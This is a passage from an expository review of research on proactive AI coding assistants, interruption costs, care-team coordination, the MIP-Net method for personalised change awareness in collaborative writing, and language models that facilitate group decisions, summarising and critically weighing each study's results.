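Programming assistants now offer suggestions unasked, so researchers can study interruptions during real work. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) added to a working assistant a model that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. This step was still missing in 2013. The model uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent refusals, and it blocks suggestions that the programmer is unlikely to accept.

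Over four months, the filter blocked about 35% of suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. The filter alone cannot explain a rise that large. Programmers would originally have accepted about 18 of every 100 suggestions, so even if they would have refused all 35 of the blocked ones, the rate among the remaining 65 would be only 28%. Something else must have changed, perhaps the tasks or the users' habits, but a before-and-after comparison of nine regular users isn't enough to identify it. Al Awad and colleagues also didn't measure whether the accepted code improved the work.

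In *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues had 65 students program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions unasked. All three versions increased the percentage of test cases that the students' code passed, by 12% to 18%. Part of this gain may have come from better information, because only the versions that made unasked suggestions could see the student's code.

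The students' opinions varied more than their results. Of the students who used the two calmer versions, 80% in one group and 90% in the other preferred their version to the ordinary assistant. The third version waited only 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, and showed five at a time instead of three. Only 47% preferred it, and several called it distracting or annoying, even though their test results had improved by about 12%.

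In the interruption game, the person bore part of the burden of answering while the partner got the benefit, so favouring one's own task could explain a refusal. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, programmers bore the whole burden and got the benefit themselves, yet many still disliked the frequent interruptions. Irritation therefore seems to be a separate harm that neither game scores nor counts of passed tests measure. The 2013 experiment made only one request per game, so it could hardly have detected this irritation.

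Professional programmers also responded differently at different moments. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 of them over five days of their normal work. An AI assistant offered them help 229 times, at three kinds of moments. The programmers took up 52% of offers made just after they had committed their code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's record), 46% of those made when the assistant classified their request as unclear, and 31% of those made just after they had rejected one of its edits. They actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one programmer compared these to advertising.

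This agrees with the pattern in the interruption game, where people accepted more interruptions when they had less of their own task to lose. But Kuo and colleagues varied the content along with the timing. The assistant offered to review the code after a commit, and offered explanations or alternatives after a rejected edit, so the programmers may have wanted a review more than the other kinds of help. They also responded to suggested code faster when the assistant had started the conversation (45 seconds on average, compared with 101 when the programmer had). The researchers took this as a sign of efficiency, though programmers may also save their harder questions for conversations they start themselves.

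Neither study tested whether people would have welcomed the same suggestions more from a human colleague, so it is unclear whether the partner's identity matters with current assistants. The content of the suggestions was a problem as well as their timing. Some of the students complained that suggestions were irrelevant, and only 27% of the professionals rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better suggestions.

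## What should a system tell each teammate when no plan is written down?

The agent in the interruption game always knew what to ask about. In a team caring for a child with several chronic conditions, people often don't know what their colleagues need to hear. In 2015, Amir, Grosz and colleagues, in *From Care Plans to Care Coordination*, reported on a ten-month study of such teams, mostly at a clinic of Stanford's children's hospital. They interviewed or observed 34 people, including 13 parents, eight therapists, four primary care doctors and four specialists. Each child's providers often worked for different organisations. Five features made the work hard to coordinate:

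- a flat structure, in which nobody is in charge and the team has to agree on its goals (in practice, providers usually set their own);
- loose coupling, which means that providers mostly work separately, although their treatments can conflict;
- long duration, because care continues for months or years while the child's condition changes;
- constant revision, as providers change their own plans, usually without consulting the others;
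- different time scales, since a therapist may see the child every week and a specialist only two or three times a year.

Parents carried messages between doctors. Providers who had access to each other's records often missed important information because there was so much to read. One specialist relied on "my own savvy" to work out what had happened since the last visit. The clinic held planning meetings for the main members of a team, but a specialist called these "totally not scalable".

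Under SharedPlans, team members should tell each other about changes that might affect the others' work. Amir and colleagues give the example of a gastroenterologist who switches a child from tube feeding to eating by mouth. The nutritionist clearly needs to know, and so does the respiratory therapist, because feeding and breathing often interact. But the gastroenterologist won't think to tell the respiratory therapist without knowing roughly what the therapist is doing, and the interviews showed that providers usually don't know this about each other.

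### From plans to records of past work

NED-DECOP cannot solve this problem because it needs a full model of the task. *To Share or Not to Share?* (Amir, Grosz and Stern, 2014) describes an agent that needs somewhat less. The agent is uncertain about its teammate's plan but has probabilities for the plans the teammate might be following. When it receives unexpected news, it decides whether to tell the teammate now, later or never. In a board game, its average score was within 15% of that of a team that had known in advance what news might arrive. It also beat an earlier algorithm by Kamar, Gal and Grosz that could not consider telling the teammate later.

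A care team can't supply even these probabilities. The team may agree that a child should learn to eat without a tube, but it never writes out all the steps. It does have a long history, though. A neurologist may change a prescription, but she will probably keep treating the same kinds of problems, and her treatments will keep affecting the same colleagues. In *Mutual Influence Potential Networks* (2016), Amir, Grosz and Gajos therefore proposed learning from records of who had worked on what.

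They defined the problem generally, for a team with members and objects, such as the paragraphs of a document. In each session, one member adds, changes or deletes some of the objects. When a member starts a new session, the system has to choose which objects to tell that member about, using only the record of past sessions and staying within a limit called the communication budget. The chosen objects should be relevant, which roughly means that knowing about them would affect what the member does next.

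### Learning who works on what

The running example is a grant proposal by Alice, Bob and Chris. The system keeps a Mutual Influence Potential Network, or MIP-Net, with a node for each person and each paragraph. A link between a person and a paragraph shows how much that person has worked on it. A link between two paragraphs shows how often people have edited both in the same session.

On Monday, Alice edits paragraph 3, deletes paragraph 4 and writes a new paragraph 5. The system then updates the network:

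1. It adds a node for paragraph 5.
2. It adds 1 to the weight of the links between Alice and paragraphs 3, 4 and 5. Her link to paragraph 3, for example, rises from 1 to 2.
3. It adds 1 to the link between each pair of these paragraphs (3 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 5).

Paragraph 4 keeps its node, because its links still help to show which other paragraphs belong together.

*Personalized Change Awareness*, a 2019 paper by Amir, Grosz and colleagues, refined the method in two ways. First, larger edits add more weight to a link. Rewriting much of a paragraph might add 0.4, and correcting a typo only 0.07. Second, links lose weight when they aren't renewed. After Alice's session, the system takes her links to the paragraphs she didn't edit and multiplies their weights by a number such as 0.9. It does the same to the links between paragraphs that she didn't edit together. At that rate, if nobody edits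 two paragraphs together for ten sessions, the link between them falls to 35% of its original weight.

If people tend to edit a paragraph of results along with a paragraph of the introduction, the link between the two grows stronger, whatever the reason. The system therefore does not need to understand the proposal.

### Ranking the changes

Chris opens the proposal on Tuesday after two days away, and the communication budget is two paragraphs. An algorithm called MIP-DOI gives each paragraph that has changed since his last session a score:

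score = α × general importance + β₁ × closeness to Chris + β₂ × closeness to his current focus

General importance is the total weight of the paragraph's links. The current focus is the paragraph Chris starts working on, if the system can tell which one that is. The designer sets the weights α, β₁ and β₂. A high α favours paragraphs that matter to the whole team, a high β₁ those related to Chris's usual work, and a high β₂ those related to what he is doing now. The system shows Chris the two paragraphs with the highest scores.

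To measure closeness, Amir and colleagues adapted a formula by Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar:

closeness(x, y) = Σ 1 / ln W(u)

The sum is over every node u linked to both x and y, and W(u) is the total weight of u's links. When the system compares a changed paragraph with Chris, these shared neighbours are paragraphs that Chris has worked on and that someone has edited together with the changed one.

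As a constructed example, suppose that Alice has changed two paragraphs. The first shares two neighbours with Chris, whose total weights are 4 and 8. Its closeness is 1/ln 4 + 1/ln 8 = 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.20. The second shares one neighbour, with a total weight of 20, so its closeness is 1/ln 20 = 0.33. If the two are otherwise equal, Chris sees the first one first. The neighbour with a weight of 20 counts for less because many people have probably worked on it, which makes it weak evidence of what concerns Chris in particular. (The formula only makes sense for weights above 1, since ln 1 is 0, so a program has to treat very weakly linked neighbours separately.)

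### Predicting edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's records show what people edited but not what they would have liked to know, so Amir, Grosz and Gajos tested whether the network could predict which paragraphs an editor would change next. They assumed that editors care about changes to those paragraphs. They used 24 of Wikipedia's "featured" articles and measured precision at five, the share of the five top-ranked paragraphs that the editor changed.

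Ranking by general importance scored 0.877, ranking by closeness to the editor 0.814, and an equal mix 0.843, so personalisation did not help on average. Even a random ranking scored 0.695, because editors often change much of an article at once. The researchers explained that Wikipedia's editors rarely divide up the work and that most revise an article only once, so the system can learn little about them. On eight of the articles, mostly longer ones, rankings that took the editor into account did best.

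The network was useful even without personalisation. Ranking paragraphs by how often people had edited them scored 0.711, far below ranking them by general importance. This may be because general importance also counts a paragraph's links to other paragraphs.

### Finding hidden conflicts in a simulation

The researchers also wanted a test in which they knew exactly which information was relevant. They simulated five partners who take turns colouring the points of a graph, where points joined by a line must have different colours. Each partner works mainly on one cluster of points. The algorithm has a record of who changed which points, but not of which points are joined. Each turn, it can give a partner information on three points. A point is relevant if a line joins it to one that the partner is about to change.

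When the algorithm chose points using only the partner's current focus, 40% of its choices were relevant in the first 15 rounds and 69% in later rounds. When it used only closeness to the partner, 33% were relevant in the first 15 rounds and 42% in later rounds. Giving some weight to general importance improved the choices at first, when the network was still sparse, but made them worse later.

When the focus was known, 72% of the chosen points lay outside the partner's main cluster, where a person would be most likely to miss a conflict. But the task suited the method, because the simulated partners tended to change points near each other in the graph, so points that changed together were also likely to constrain each other. In real work, people may overlook such a connection.

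### Does it help people write together?

For the 2019 experiment, Amir and colleagues recruited 18 students and divided them into six teams of three. Each team updated summaries of three news stories from 2016: Brexit, the coup attempt in Turkey and the US primaries. Two members had their own subjects, such as politics and economics, and the third edited the whole summary. In each 12-minute session, the two specialists had to add ten news items without repeating or contradicting the rest of the text. Almost all teams did four rounds of editing over seven to ten days.

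When students returned to a summary, the system highlighted changes their teammates had made. Each team used three displays, one per story. One highlighted all the changes, typically 10 to 15, another highlighted up to five chosen at random, and the third highlighted up to five chosen by MIP-DOI. The system had no way to predict which paragraph a student would start with, so the MIP-DOI score omitted the student's current focus, which had been its most useful part in the simulation.

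| Average result | Personalised | Random | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (5 to 35, lower is better) | 18.2 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
| News items added (out of 10) | 6.92 | 6.92 | 5.67 |
| Quality of the text (1 to 3) | 2.80 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| "Seeing the changes did not help me" (1 to 7, lower is better) | 3.12 | 4.29 | 4.06 |
| Preference (1 is best, 3 is worst) | 1.83 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

Students who saw fewer changes reported less work and added about 22% more items. This was true even when the system chose the changes at random, so the gains came from showing fewer changes rather than from choosing them well.

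Students also found the personalised changes more helpful than random changes or the full display, and the quality of the text was slightly higher than with random changes. Text quality did not differ significantly between the personalised and full displays, and neither did students' preferences among the three. Half of the general editors liked the full display best and the other half liked it least, which is a reason to let people set their own communication budget.

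The gain in quality came mainly from putting news items in the right place. Judges marked down 19% of items for their placement with the personalised display, 22% with the full display and 29% with the random one. Amir and colleagues write in their introduction that the personalised summaries contained fewer conflicts and repetitions than the random ones, but their detailed results do not support this. Judges marked down 33% of items for conflicts with the personalised display and 30% with the random one, and 7% for repetition with both. The experiment therefore shows no benefit from personalising the display when it comes to avoiding conflicts, which was the original reason for sharing information.

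The quality result is also uncertain because it comes from only 18 summaries. The statistical test treated 719 paragraphs as independent, although paragraphs in the same summary had the same editors and display.

### What the network cannot learn

A MIP-Net starts empty, so its first choices are poor. Amir and colleagues expect this to matter less in writing, because a new document is short and its changes are easy to follow. They also suggest building known structure into the network at the start, such as the sections of a document or a medical classification of related conditions. Care teams would need this initial structure more than writers, because a specialist who sees a child twice a year provides few sessions to learn from.

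The network is also slow to adjust when people change roles. Letting links fade over time helps, but the right rate is hard to set. If links fade too slowly, Chris keeps getting updates about his old job. If they fade too fast, the system loses connections that matter only a few times a year. Amir and colleagues propose letting people say what they are about to work on and rate the changes they see.

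The experiment prevented the students from talking to each other so that the displays would be their only source of information about changes. Real co-authors would mention some of the important changes themselves, which might reduce the benefit of highlighting them. Amir and colleagues suggest extending the method to a team's other communication channels. They also propose warning people while they are still editing. For example, if the politics editor adds the new prime minister's views on the European single market, the system could point out that the economy section may need a change too.

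A more basic problem is that the network learns which things people have changed together, not which things they should have changed together. If a gastroenterologist and a respiratory therapist have never adjusted their treatments to each other, the record may contain little or no link between feeding and breathing. The system would then be least likely to mention the connection to the teams that most need to hear about it. User feedback would not correct this, because people can't rate a change the system never showed them. Adding medical knowledge from outside the record could correct it.

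### Language models that help groups share what they know

A language model can read what team members write, so it does not have to rely on counts of past edits. Two recent experiments tested whether one can help a group pool information. Both used a hidden profile task, in which each member has some facts that the others lack, and the group can identify the best option only by combining those facts. In both experiments, the model could read the discussion but not the members' private facts.

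Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. In 70 of the groups, the model GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds that encouraged quiet members to contribute and kept track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned, on average, 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. In 61% of them, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups without help.

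Their decisions were no better. 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups with the model had counted the pros and cons they had mentioned, 63% of them would have chosen the best city. Many groups therefore had the information they needed but didn't use it.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. After new messages in the chat, GPT-5 rated how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It intervened only if it rated one of these above 70 out of 100. With this help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

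Better timing may explain the difference between the two experiments, but the newer model, the arguments for other candidates, or an easier task may also explain it. Alsobay and colleagues gave all five members facts that favoured the same wrong city. In the hiring task, the members started with different favourites, so they had a reason to compare their facts.

Neither model reduced the workload people reported, but the shorter lists of changes in the writing experiment did. A likely reason is that a facilitator adds messages to a discussion, while a communication budget removes some of what people have to read.

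Córdova and colleagues also compared private messages to each member with messages to the whole group. Both led to the same share of correct decisions, but people rated the group messages higher on seven of eight questions. One person who received private messages disliked that the model "had different responses for every group member".

The same complaint could apply to MIP-DOI, which also shows each person something different. If Chris sees a change that Bob does not, neither knows what the other has seen, and teammates need some of that knowledge to coordinate. A specialist in the care study had a similar problem with notes sent to colleagues: "You don't know if [other providers] read it". A system that personalises information could reduce this uncertainty by showing which teammates also received each item.
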